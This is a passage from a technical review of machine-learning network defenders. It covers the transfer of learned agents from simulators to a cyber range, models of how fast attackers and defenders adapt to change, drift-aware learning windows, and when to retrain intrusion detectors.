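| Fixed rules and learned encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The encoder reduced the gap between the simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 points, a result Saika and colleagues emphasise, but only by making the agent much worse in CyberWheel. The agent did no better in NetSecGame, so on this evidence the fixed rules alone are the better choice. The encoder did help in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, whose observations differ more from CyberWheel's. There the agent won all 20 games with the encoder and none with the fixed rules alone, though 20 games in one scenario are a small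 test.

On emulated virtual machines, the transferred agents chose similar actions to agents trained for that setting. This does not guarantee similar success, and Saika and colleagues leave full results on emulated machines to future work.

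## Defence agents moved from a simulator to a cyber range

Researchers have tested few learned defenders outside a simulator. McFadden and colleagues judged that 41% of the 66 papers they reviewed used environments that were at least partly contrived or oversimplified. One of the larger trials outside a simulator is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, mostly at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Their agents trained in a simulator and then defended a network on a cyber range without further training.

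The network has 37 virtual machines on Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Simulated staff exchange emails, open files and use remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally connects to other machines. An automated attack tool called Lore tries to spread through the network from one host. Every 30 seconds, the defender receives any new alerts and can shut down a host, isolate it from the other subnets, or wait. Each episode lasts two hours, or 240 steps, and the trial ran for 134 episodes.

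Training used 2 million simulated steps, which would take almost two years on the range at that pace. The simulator varied the attacker's strategy, the attacker's starting point and the network's layout, so both learned agents had some domain randomisation. The clean-alert agent trained with alerts that were always correct, while the noisy-alert agent trained with random errors in the reporting of attack steps, which are particular kinds of intrusion activity on particular parts of the network. Each attack step had a 1% chance of being misreported, either appearing in the alerts when it had not happened or being absent when it had. This is a narrow form of domain randomisation because the error rate never changes.

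### A network described by facts

The agents receive the state of the network as a database of facts. Separate facts might give the file server's availability rating, identify the subnet it connects to, and record a suspected intrusion attempt on it. The program adds a host's facts when the host joins the network and deletes them when the host leaves.

The Vejde framework turns this database into a graph. Some nodes represent things, such as hosts and user accounts. Others represent facts, and each fact is linked to the things it concerns. As with other graph models, the policy doesn't need retraining when the computer network grows or shrinks. The policy receives a thing's type but not its name, so two staff computers look identical until a connection or an alert distinguishes them. In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) tested the framework on eight kinds of decision problem. On unseen instances,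 its policies scored on average nearly as well as conventional neural networks trained on those instances.

This scheme can accommodate new hosts, but its vocabulary covers only nine types of asset, 49 attack steps and two defences. Anything else, including a new kind of event, would need new vocabulary and probably new training. The KTH team also sorted the monitoring software's alerts into attack steps by hand, using a week of data from Lore and the simulated staff on the same network. So although the policy was moved to the range without further training, the program that translated its alerts had already been fitted to that network and attacker.

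### Harm from attack and from defence

An outside party rated each type of host from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). These ratings reflect how much it matters that the host's data stay secret, that they stay correct, and that the host keeps running. The cost at each step is

(sum of C + I over compromised hosts) + (sum of A over hosts shut down) + ½ (sum of A over isolated hosts).

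The return is the negative of the total penalty over the episode, so a perfect score is 0. A staff computer has C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5. The penalty is 7 points a step if the attacker controls the computer, 5 if the defender shuts it down and 2.5 if the defender isolates it. The agents cannot switch a machine back on, so shutting down a healthy staff computer halfway through an episode adds 600 points to the penalty.

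The trial used two versions of the attacker. The guided attacker targets only machines on the quickest route to the payroll server, while the exploratory attacker chooses targets more randomly and has more actions. The table gives mean results with simulated staff present. The fixed rule applies a defence wherever there is an alert.

| Defender | Exploratory: return | From attack | From defence | Guided: return | From attack | From defence |
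|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −10,875 | −10,875 | 0 | −2,883 | −2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | −12,157 | −2,050 | −10,107 | −9,525 | −1,479 | −8,046 |
| Clean-alert agent | −14,270 | −1,815 | −12,456 | −13,205 | −1,435 | −11,770 |
| Noisy-alert agent | −8,597 | −3,032 | −5,565 | −5,812 | −1,655 | −4,157 |
| Human operators | −2,875 | −1,806 | −1,069 | −2,956 | −2,141 | −815 |

The clean-alert agent prevented 83% of the exploratory attacker's harm, but its defences cost more than the harm they prevented. The noisy-alert agent let more of the attack through, but its defences cost less than half as much. It also waited more often (94% of the time, compared with 85%), as one would expect from an agent trained on alerts that might be wrong.

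### Why doing nothing beat the trained agents

If no defender acts, the guided attacker causes 2,883 points of harm, which is the most a defender can prevent. Keeping three healthy staff computers switched off for a whole episode loses the defender 3,600 points, so a defender that stopped the attack immediately but made those three mistakes would still do worse than one that never acted. The clean-alert agent prevented 1,448 points of harm but lost 11,770 through its defensive actions, equivalent to keeping nearly ten staff computers off throughout. The noisy-alert agent prevented 1,228 points and lost 4,157.

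The exploratory attacker does far more damage when nobody intervenes, so a defender can prevent more harm. Against this attacker, the noisy-alert agent used 5,565 points of defence to prevent 7,843 points of harm.

Nyberg and colleagues estimate that harm from attack would have to count roughly 30% more for any agent to do better than taking no action against the guided attacker. Their averages support this estimate only for episodes without simulated staff, where the noisy-alert agent would need an increase of about 25%. With simulated staff, harm from attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much as it does now.

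In the file server's ratings, C + I and A both equal 4, so shutting it down gains nothing, even when compromise is certain, unless doing so also stops the attacker from moving on. The cost function adds up harm step by step, so an attacker who takes over the payroll server for the last ten minutes causes only 140 points of harm, even though that may be long enough to steal its data. An organisation that cares more about such a theft could reasonably reject the conclusion that doing nothing was best.

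### Which changes mattered

The researchers varied the network, the attacker and the presence of staff, and used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each factor affected each agent.

Removing hosts made no significant difference, which is what the database of facts was meant to achieve. But the test was mild, because the researchers chose the hosts from only three candidates, none on the guided attacker's route, and the simulator had already varied the layout in training.

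The attacker's strategy had the largest effect, but much of that effect has little to do with generalisation. A defender that never acts has no learned policy that could fail to transfer, yet its loss also nearly quadrupled against the exploratory attacker. The agents were also not trained against Lore, so both versions of it were unfamiliar to them.

Ordinary staff activity worsened the average return against the guided attacker by 80% for the noisy-alert agent, 101% for the fixed rule and 109% for the clean-alert agent. Most of the loss came from unnecessary defences. The clean-alert agent and the fixed rule also let the attacker do more harm, perhaps because it had more time while they dealt with false alerts.

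Staff activity worsened returns by only 5% to 14% against the exploratory attacker. That attacker tries to connect to staff computers and sets off alerts there even when no staff are present, so adding staff made less difference.

### False alerts from ordinary work

To measure false alerts, the team recorded the network with no attacker and no defender. The false alert rate per attack step in each 30-second interval averaged 1.7% without staff and 3.3% with staff. Both rates are above the 1% that the noisy-alert agent trained on, and the clean-alert agent was trained without any false alerts.

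A simplified calculation shows why the difference could matter. Suppose an attack on a staff computer is under way in 1% of intervals and always raises an alert. Isolating the computer carries a penalty of 2.5 points a step and prevents a loss of 7, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 36%.

| False alert rate | Where it applies | Chance that an alert is genuine | Does isolating pay? |
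|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Clean-alert training | 100% | Yes |
| 1% | Noisy-alert training | 50% | Yes |
| 1.7% | Range without staff | 37% | Barely |
| 3.3% | Range with staff | 23% | No |

A policy that learned to isolate computers at a 1% false alert rate would therefore lose points by doing the same at 3.3%.

The trial is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The fixed rule had no training data to drift away from, yet its return also fell by 101%, so part of the decline must come from the task becoming harder. No agent trained at 3.3%, so nobody knows how much training at that more realistic rate would have helped. Matching the rate might not be enough, because the training errors were random, while real false alerts probably cluster around particular people and tasks.

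The rate of missed alerts also differed from training. Because of a technical fault, the translation program never reported attack steps that connected to other subnets, so the miss rate for these steps was 100% instead of 1%. The team did not measure the miss rates for other kinds of attack step.

In an earlier simulation study, *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained defenders at 15 combinations of false and missed alert rates. The learned policies beat a fixed rule in 13 of them, but each policy was tested only at the error rates it had trained on. They left tests at other rates for future work. The cyber range provided one such test, although many other conditions changed at the same time.

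### Five operators and one network

The human operators were five people with experience in log analysis, all tested with simulated staff present. The two who faced the exploratory attacker let through about as much harm as the clean-alert agent, at less than a tenth of its defence cost. Of the three who faced the guided attacker, only one, with a return of −2,372, did better than the average for doing nothing.

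The operators could consult the monitoring system's dashboard, but the agents saw only alerts that the program had translated into attack steps. The team designed that translation to catch as many attacks as possible, accepting more false alerts as a result. Better information may therefore explain part of the human advantage, and five people are too few to measure how large that advantage is.

The agents' averages are also uncertain. Each agent had about 30 episodes, or roughly eight for each combination of attacker and staff presence. Against the exploratory attacker with staff present, the noisy-alert agent's returns had a standard deviation of 4,745, partly because it sometimes let the attacker into the staff computers. With eight episodes, its lead of 2,278 points over doing nothing is about 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent also did better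 than doing nothing in the episodes without staff, which makes a real advantage more plausible. Its lead over the clean-alert agent is more than three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

Those calculations cover variation between episodes but not between training runs. Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs for this reason, but the KTH results come from a single policy of each kind, and a second noisy-alert agent might have behaved differently. All the episodes also ran on one network, so the trial cannot show how either agent would perform in another organisation.

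### What the simulator left out

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between a simulator and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and real networks, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn continuous network activity into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that an agent needs.

The KTH team ran into both. Orders to shut down or isolate a host sometimes failed, but the system treated them as successful. In an early version, isolating a host also cut off its alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there. The simulated staff could turn on machines that the defender had turned off, until the team removed that ability. The attacker's starting host ran no monitoring software because of a mistake that nobody noticed during the trial. The defender could therefore never fully expel the attacker,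 although this was possible in the simulator.

In some early rounds, a fault kept Lore from attacking properly, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. The team discovered the fault only when they compared the agents with a baseline that took no action, which scored very well because Lore was barely attacking.

### Other tests on emulated networks

Emulated networks run real software on virtual machines or in containers, which are lighter isolated environments. Few reports describe moving defenders onto them, and the results are mixed. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate for policies moved from CybORG, the CAGE simulator, to its matching emulator. Hicks and colleagues report that a British defence programme had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware, but only after considerable engineering work.

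Nyberg and colleagues found no earlier evaluation as large as theirs. However, *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) had already tested defenders on a replica with 64 nodes, though these ran in containers and 25 of them were switches. Its researchers recorded alerts on the replica for 10,000 intervals of 30 seconds, about three and a half days, and built the simulator's alert patterns from those measurements instead of guessing the error rate. The learned strategies did almost as well on the replica as in simulation.

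This is good evidence for measuring a network's normal alerts before training, but weaker evidence about drift, because the measurements and the test used the same replica. The emulated clients also arrived at a constant average rate, so the workload never shifted as it did when the KTH team added staff.

Du and Kiekintveld avoided the move from a simulator by training their defender directly on an emulated network with eight hosts and simulated users. The training ran for three days on eight parallel copies of the network. The defender learned a model of the network from this experience and did most of its practice inside the model. The model had separate parts for the effects of the defender's actions and for user activity. Without this separation, the average loss rose from 48 to 62 against a cautious attacker and from 38 to 48 against a bolder one.

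In Du and Kiekintveld's tests, doing nothing did worse than every other option, including random actions, with losses of 178 and 285. The KTH result for the guided attacker therefore does not generalise to other networks and cost functions. Du and Kiekintveld trained and tested on the same network with the same two attackers, so their results do not measure transfer. They report that when user activity suddenly increased during an episode, the model briefly failed to distinguish the increase from the effects of the defender's own actions.

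New monitoring software can cause a shift even if the network, its users and the attacker stay the same. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested two rule-based agents on the same 11 events written in three log formats. Five events belonged to an attack, and three were harmless actions that resembled it. Both agents detected the whole attack in every format, but in one format, one agent could not identify the process responsible for two of the five malicious events. A defender acting on that result might shut down the wrong thing.

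Separately, the harmless lookalikes lowered precision but did not change recall. Precision was 100% without them, 62% with three, and 29% when the researchers repeated each one four times. The experiment was small and used prepared logs, but it isolates the effect of harmless activity more cleanly than the KTH trial could.

A defender could also test a response before using it. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a language-model planner that tries recovery actions on a replica of the affected system. This could reveal that isolating a host would also cut off its alerts, if the replica includes the monitoring system. Staff would have to keep the replica up to date, because an action that works on last month's configuration could fail on the current one.

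## Modelling how fast attackers and defenders adapt

When a network changes, attack agents, detectors and response agents all go out of date, and whichever side catches up sooner gains an advantage. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, a study of a learned attacker in industrial control systems, give a formula for this process. The probability that the attacker has adapted to a changed plant by time t is

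P(t) = 1 − e^(−κt),

where κ is the adaptation rate. The same formula can describe a defender.

If a model that has not yet adapted always has the same chance of doing so in the next moment, the probability that it has adapted by time t is 1 − e^(−κt), where κ is the rate of adaptation. If t is divided into n short steps, the chance of adapting in any one step is about κt/n, so the chance of getting through all n steps without adapting is (1 − κt/n)ⁿ. This approaches e^(−κt) as the steps get shorter. If κ is 0.1 a day, the probability of having adapted is 50% after 7 days and 95% after 30, and the average wait is 1/κ, or 10 days.

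### Where the simple formula fails

A constant κ means that past experience makes no difference. A model that has struggled for 29 days is no more likely to succeed on the next day than it was on the first. Pasikhani and colleagues themselves write that κ starts small and rises as the attacker meets more observations from the new setting. In that case the formula has to add up the rate over time:

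P(t) = 1 − exp(−∫κ(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

Suppose κ starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each day. The integral is then 0.005t², which gives a probability of 22% on day 7. Putting that day's rate of 0.07 into the original formula would give 39%, because it would treat the rate as having been 0.07 from the start.

The original formula also implies that every model adapts eventually, which is not always possible. A defender with a fixed list of hosts can never restore a host that is missing from the list, however long it trains. A ceiling c, the share of cases in which adaptation is possible at all, allows for this. Some models, on the other hand, work in a new configuration from the first day. If a is the share that do, the full formula is

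P(t) = a + (c − a)[1 − exp(−∫κ(s)ds)].

| Assumptions | Day 7 | Day 20 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.1 throughout | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| κ rises by 0.01 a day from zero | 22% | 86% | 99% |
| κ = 0.1, ceiling of 80% | 40% | 69% | 76% |
| κ = 0.1, half work from the start | 75% | 93% | 98% |

The terms a and κ separate two benefits of training that are easy to confuse, better starting performance and faster learning. Domain randomisation is mainly meant to raise a, while meta-learning is meant to raise κ. GAP's high starting reward on a new flaw, for instance, is evidence about a but does not show how fast GAP learned afterwards.

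Even the full formula treats adaptation as all or nothing, whereas real models often recover gradually. Anyone using it has to choose a standard for when a model has adapted, such as winning 90% of test episodes, and κ depends on that choice.

### An industrial test of transfer

Pasikhani and colleagues do not estimate κ. In the experiment that comes closest to doing so, they moved the attacker to three simulated factory scenes and changed the conditions there. In the main tests, sensor noise was 20% higher, the controller's timing varied by 6 milliseconds either way, conveyors and pumps responded 10% more strongly, and items arrived 12% more often. The attacker still transferred to all three scenes.

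The researchers did not retrain the attacker for these tests, so the results measure transfer (*a* in the full formula) and give no information about κ. They are also weaker evidence about unplanned changes because training had already varied noise, equipment response and sampling times, so several of the changes were of a familiar kind even though the scenes were new. The exponential formula therefore remains an assumption in this study.

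### How often to reconfigure

A defender can cause drift on purpose. Suppose it reconfigures the network every T days, and each change sends the attacker back to the beginning. Averaging P(t) over one interval gives the share of the time for which the attacker is adapted:

1 − (1 − e^(−κT))/(κT).

With κ = 0.1 per day, the attacker is adapted 28% of the time if the defender reconfigures every 7 days and 68% of the time if it reconfigures every 30 days. When κT is small, this share is roughly κT/2, so halving an already short interval roughly halves the share.

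These figures depend heavily on how adaptation begins. If κ starts at zero and rises by 0.01 a day, reconfiguring weekly keeps the attacker's share down to about 8%, while reconfiguring every 30 days allows 58%. Frequent reconfiguration works best against an attacker that learns slowly at first, and achieves little against one that needs no adaptation, such as the language-model agent ReAct when only the addresses change. If half of attackers work in any new configuration from the start, the earlier weekly figure of 28% rises to 64%.

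The reset may also be incomplete. If the defender rotates among a few configurations, an attacker that remembers them needs only to recognise which one has returned. Some changes leave the attacker's knowledge intact. For example, renumbering the network does not affect what an agent has learned if it describes machines by role.

Reconfiguration also disrupts the defender's model. The next table assumes that the defender readapts at a rate of 0.5 a day, five times as fast as the attacker, and that the two adapt independently.

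| Days between changes | Attacker adapted | Defender adapted | Attacker adapted but defender not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 48% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 28% | 72% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 68% | 93% | 1.1% |

The best interval depends on what an adapted defender can do. If an adapted defender can stop even an adapted attacker, the last column matters most, and changing the network every three days is worse than every 30. If an adapted attacker usually gets through anyway, the first column of percentages matters more, and shorter intervals are better. But daily changes would leave the defender's model out of date nearly 80% of the time, which would cause false alarms.

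The defender knows about the change in advance, an advantage that the formula leaves out. The defender can record the new settings, train on a simulation of them and switch models at the moment the network changes. This preparation raises the defender's a without raising the attacker's.

### How much past data to keep

A model that relearns from recent data needs enough samples to average out chance, but older samples describe a system that no longer exists. A simple model of this trade-off puts the error at

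√(d/w) + Δw,

where w is the number of recent samples it keeps. The first term is the error from having too few samples, and the second is the error from samples that are out of date. The complexity d is the largest number of points that the available models can sort into two classes in every possible way. For a straight boundary drawn on nine measurements, d is 10. The drift Δ is the most that any model's error rate can change from one sample to the next.

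Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window,

w = (√d / (2Δ))^(2/3).

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, which allows error rates to move by one percentage point every thousand samples, the best window is about 2,900 samples.

| Samples kept | Error from too few samples | Error from old samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
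| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

The window length need not be exact, since any window between about 1,500 and 5,500 samples keeps the total error within one percentage point of the minimum. If drift becomes eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long and its error doubles.

*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) proves an upper limit on how much worse a model trained on the most recent samples can be than the best model available. The model used here is a simplified version of that result, with the same two terms but with their constants set to 1. If the constant on the first term were 4, the best window would be about 7,400 samples, so the figure of 2,900 is only a rough guide to the scale.

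The theory also assumes independent samples. At one reading a minute, 2,900 readings cover two days, but consecutive readings in a water plant are so similar that they contain far less information than 2,900 independent samples would.

With the best window, the error grows in proportion to (dΔ)^(1/3). Mohri and Muñoz Medina credit this rate to Long and report that Barve and Long proved it cannot be improved in the general case. More data cannot remove this error, because older samples go out of date as new ones arrive.

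*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies an easier case, in which the inputs keep the same distribution and one of the available models is always exactly right. The learner discards all examples before a certain point and chooses the model with the fewest mistakes on the rest. Its error stays below ε if the drift is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). The paper also proves that, for two common families of models, including those with a single straight boundary, no learner can tolerate drift of more than a constant times ε²/d, whatever its computing power. An operator who wants half the error can therefore tolerate only a quarter of the drift in this case, compared with an eighth in the general case of Mohri and Muñoz Medina.

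In practice nobody knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that doesn't need it. The algorithm adapts to the data without explicitly estimating the drift, and its error is almost as low as if it were given the drift in advance. It can also do better than a method that relies on an overcautious guess at the drift.

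A fixed window suits slow, steady drift. After a sudden change, the operator should start a new window and archive the older samples in case the old conditions return.

### Regret in a changing environment

Another branch of theory adds up the losses from drift over a whole period. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and the total loss from making the best decision at each moment. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) set a limit, called the variation budget, on the total change over the period and ask how low regret can be in the worst case. They identify the conditions under which a learner's average loss approaches the best possible in the long run.

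The window calculation shows why the budget matters. Suppose that V is the total drift over N samples, spread evenly, so that Δ = V/N. The average error is then proportional to (dV/N)^(1/3), and the total over all N samples is proportional to

d^(1/3) V^(1/3) N^(2/3).

If V stays fixed while N grows, as when a company reconfigures its network once and then leaves it alone, the average error falls towards zero. If the network keeps changing at the same rate, V grows along with N and the average error never disappears. Besbes and colleagues call this extra error the "price of non-stationarity".

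These guarantees do not fully cover an intelligent opponent. In Helmbold and Long's model, for example, an adversary chooses the whole sequence of changes before the learner sees any data, whereas a real attacker can watch how the detector responds before deciding what to change.

### A defender that chooses how to update

In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) had a learned attacker and a learned defender take turns adapting to each other. They divided recorded network traffic into 120 batches. On its turn, the attacker treated the detector as fixed and learned to alter malicious traffic so that the detector would misclassify it. The defender then received the altered traffic and a new batch, and updated the detector. The traffic came from CICIDS-2017 and ACI-IoT, a newer recording from a network of household devices.

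The defender does not inspect traffic itself. It learns which of four methods to use for updating a conventional detector, and it can use several on one batch. It bases the choice on the detector's accuracy and error rates and on measures of how far the new data differ from the old. If accuracy exceeds a target, the reward is 10. Otherwise it is

50 × (change in accuracy) − 10 × (share of the training data used).

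An update that raises accuracy by two percentage points and uses 5% of the data therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Update method | What the detector learns from | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Samples it is unsure about | 0.22 |
| Online learning | Random samples from the latest batch | 0.15 |
| Continual learning | A mixture of clear and uncertain samples | −1.47 |
| Pseudo-labelling | Its own confident labels | −4.66 |

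As training went on, the defender used pseudo-labelling less and came to rely mainly on active and online learning. This fits the findings on malware classifiers, where training on a model's own labels was risky under strong drift. Random samples did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, and Rivas and colleagues recommend a small random sample to organisations that are short of time. They add that active learning can fail when the detector is overconfident, because it finds too few uncertain samples to learn from.

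The average rewards do not give a controlled comparison of the methods, because the defender chose each method at different times and in different situations. They also combine the change in accuracy with the amount of training data used, so a reward of −4.66 could mean that accuracy fell by nine points, or that it did not change but the update used almost half of the training data. A defender that always used random samples would be a useful baseline, but the paper does not report one.

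Accuracy shows more clearly who was winning. The following figures are averages over three attackers, each trained with a different learning method. For ACI-IoT, they are balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally.

| Recording | Detector | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017 | Original | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| CICIDS-2017 | Updated by the defender | 93.9% | 77.3% |
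| ACI-IoT | Original | 95.2% | 69.2% |
| ACI-IoT | Updated by the defender | 83.9% | 67.5% |

On CICIDS-2017, the update raised accuracy under attack by 11 points but lowered accuracy before the attack by 3 points. On ACI-IoT, the update slightly lowered accuracy under attack. The attack caused a smaller drop than it did without the update, but only because the updated detector started from a lower accuracy.

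Rivas and colleagues emphasise a gain of about 30% after two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each. Adaptation therefore takes few samples, but it could still take many days, because the defender's reward depends on measured accuracy and somebody has to supply correct labels. The researchers note that analysts often identify malicious traffic only after an incident. Each recording covers only five days, so the experiment contains little of the ordinary drift that a detector would encounter over months.

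### When each side's success undoes the other's

In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) trained several attackers to behave differently from one another and ran them against a detector in turn, retraining the detector after each. On a mixture of ordinary and altered traffic, four successive attackers reduced the detector's accuracy to 84%, 60%, 56% and 45%. Retraining restored it to between 88% and 98% each time, but the next attacker lowered it again.

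Rivas and Piplai attribute the repeated collapses to the variety of attackers, but another of their experiments suggests that variety was not essential. When the same attacker came back for three rounds, accuracy on the mixed traffic fell to 81%, 60% and 55%, nearly the same as with three different attackers. The attacker learns again in every round, and doing so against the updated detector seems to have caused about as much damage as a new strategy.

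A small extension of the exponential model describes this kind of contest. Suppose the attacker finds a way past the current detector at rate κ_A, and the defender then repairs the detector at rate κ_D, which sends the attacker back to the start. The attacker is ahead for an average of 1/κ_D days at a time and behind for 1/κ_A days, so its long-run share of the time is

κ_A / (κ_A + κ_D).

With κ_A = 0.1 and κ_D = 0.5 a day, the attacker is ahead for 2 days out of every 12, or 17% of the time. If better tools double both rates, that share stays the same but the lead changes twice as often. A data thief may need only one short period of access, so more frequent changes could still favour the attacker.

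### When to retrain

A defender's adaptation rate depends partly on its retraining schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared schedules in 3,933 simulated runs with limited numbers of retrainings and a delay before each new model took effect. One schedule retrained at fixed intervals, another when recent errors exceeded a threshold, and a third when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate. Dasari ran each schedule with a model that changed only at retraining and with one that also updated slightly after every sample. The table shows accuracy after the drift on LUFlow, a recording of network traffic.

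| Schedule | Frozen between retrainings | Updated after every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 28.7% | 96.0% |
| Fixed intervals | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| Error threshold | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| ADWIN | 71.2% | 96.1% |

With small continuous updates, the retraining schedule made no practical difference, even if the model was never fully retrained. For frozen models, retraining at fixed intervals worked best. In Dasari's synthetic data, chance fluctuations often triggered the error threshold and used up its retrainings before the drift began, while ADWIN tended to miss gradual drift. Fixed intervals did slightly worse than the other two methods when old conditions kept returning, but that difference could be due to chance.

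A real security team should expect less benefit from continuous updates than these results show. Dasari assumed that the correct label arrived immediately after each prediction, tested only a simple linear model and added artificial drift to the recorded traffic. An accuracy of 28.7% on a two-class task suggests that this drift reversed many of the correct labels, which is harsher than most ordinary change. Continuous updates also give an attacker constant opportunities to teach the detector to treat malicious activity as normal. Fixed intervals worked well here, whereas in the Android malware study retraining only after drift alarms preserved most of the accuracy. However, that study had no limit on retraining that false alarms could use up.

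Delays shift the whole curve of the adaptation formula to the right. For the defender that readapts at 0.5 a day on a network that changes weekly, adding two days of testing and approval to every update reduces the share of time it is adapted from 72% to 45%. Dasari found a related problem when retraining and deployment took 520 steps but a new model was scheduled every 500. Every other retraining was skipped, because the system could not start one while another was still under way.

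Retraining also costs money, and a rough calculation shows how to weigh that against errors. Suppose that the error rate rises steadily after each retraining and adds g to the cost of errors each day, and that retraining costs c. Retraining every T days then costs c/T + gT/2 a day on average, which is lowest when

T = √(2c/g).

If retraining costs £500 and drift raises the daily cost of errors by £1 each day, the best interval between retrainings is about 32 days. Quadrupling the cost of retraining only doubles that interval.

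Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the case where the future decline is uncertain. They define α as the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between models from two successive periods when tested on the same data. Over H periods, the best number of retrainings is then at most

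H − √(α/L).

With 12 monthly periods and L = 0.01, this rules out retraining altogether if α is 1.5, but allows up to nine retrainings if α is 0.05, which narrows the choice very little. Regol and colleagues therefore also propose a method that forecasts how current and future models will perform and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. On seven datasets, it beat the existing methods they tested. They found that drift alarms trigger retraining far too often when retraining is expensive.

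An alarm also doesn't show whether the new model is better than the old one. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, tested this with intrusion detectors on three public datasets. In some of their set-ups, replacing the detector after every alarm did worse than never replacing it. They traced the average harm to two handicaps of the new detectors, which had to reuse the original's data scaling and trained on 512 samples per class when the original had 2,000. Giving the new detectors 2,000 samples per class improved balanced accuracy under gradual drift by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

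One safeguard is to compare the old and new detectors on a few dozen freshly labelled samples before switching. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that this helped when the new detector was at a disadvantage, but had no benefit on average when the two detectors had equal conditions. In all 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always switching did at least as well as never updating. The check is most useful soon after a reconfiguration, when the new detector has had little data to learn from.

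### Estimating the adaptation rate

Repeated trials could turn κ from an assumption into a measurement. A researcher would put a model into a series of new configurations, let it keep learning, and record how long it took to reach a fixed standard in each. If κ is constant, its best estimate is

κ = (number of trials in which the model adapted) / (total time spent unadapted).

Trials that end without success belong in the calculation because their time counts toward the denominator. Suppose a defender adapts in 16 of 20 trials, after a combined 150 days, and the other four trials each end after 30 days without adaptation. The total time is 150 + 4 × 30 = 270 days, so the estimate of κ is 16/270, or about 0.06 a day. With only 16 successes, the standard error is about a quarter of the estimate, so values between 0.03 and 0.09 are plausible.

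Alternatively, the defender may never have been able to adapt in those four configurations, in which case they contain no information about its speed. The ceiling is then 80% and κ is 16/150, or about 0.11. The two readings predict almost the same number of successes by day 10, about 9 and 10 out of 20 respectively. By day 60 they predict 97% and 80%, so a few long trials would distinguish them better than many short ones.

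The trials should use different configurations and separate training runs, since repeating one configuration with one training run would measure only chance variation. If experience drives adaptation, counting observations or practice episodes may be better than counting days. The same model would then have a higher κ per day on a busy network than on a quiet one. Existing experiments, including GAP's adaptation test, rarely report the data needed for the calculation.

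Operators could estimate κ for their own detectors from maintenance records, by noting how long the false alarm rate took to return to normal after each confirmed change. They would also have to check recall with known test attacks.
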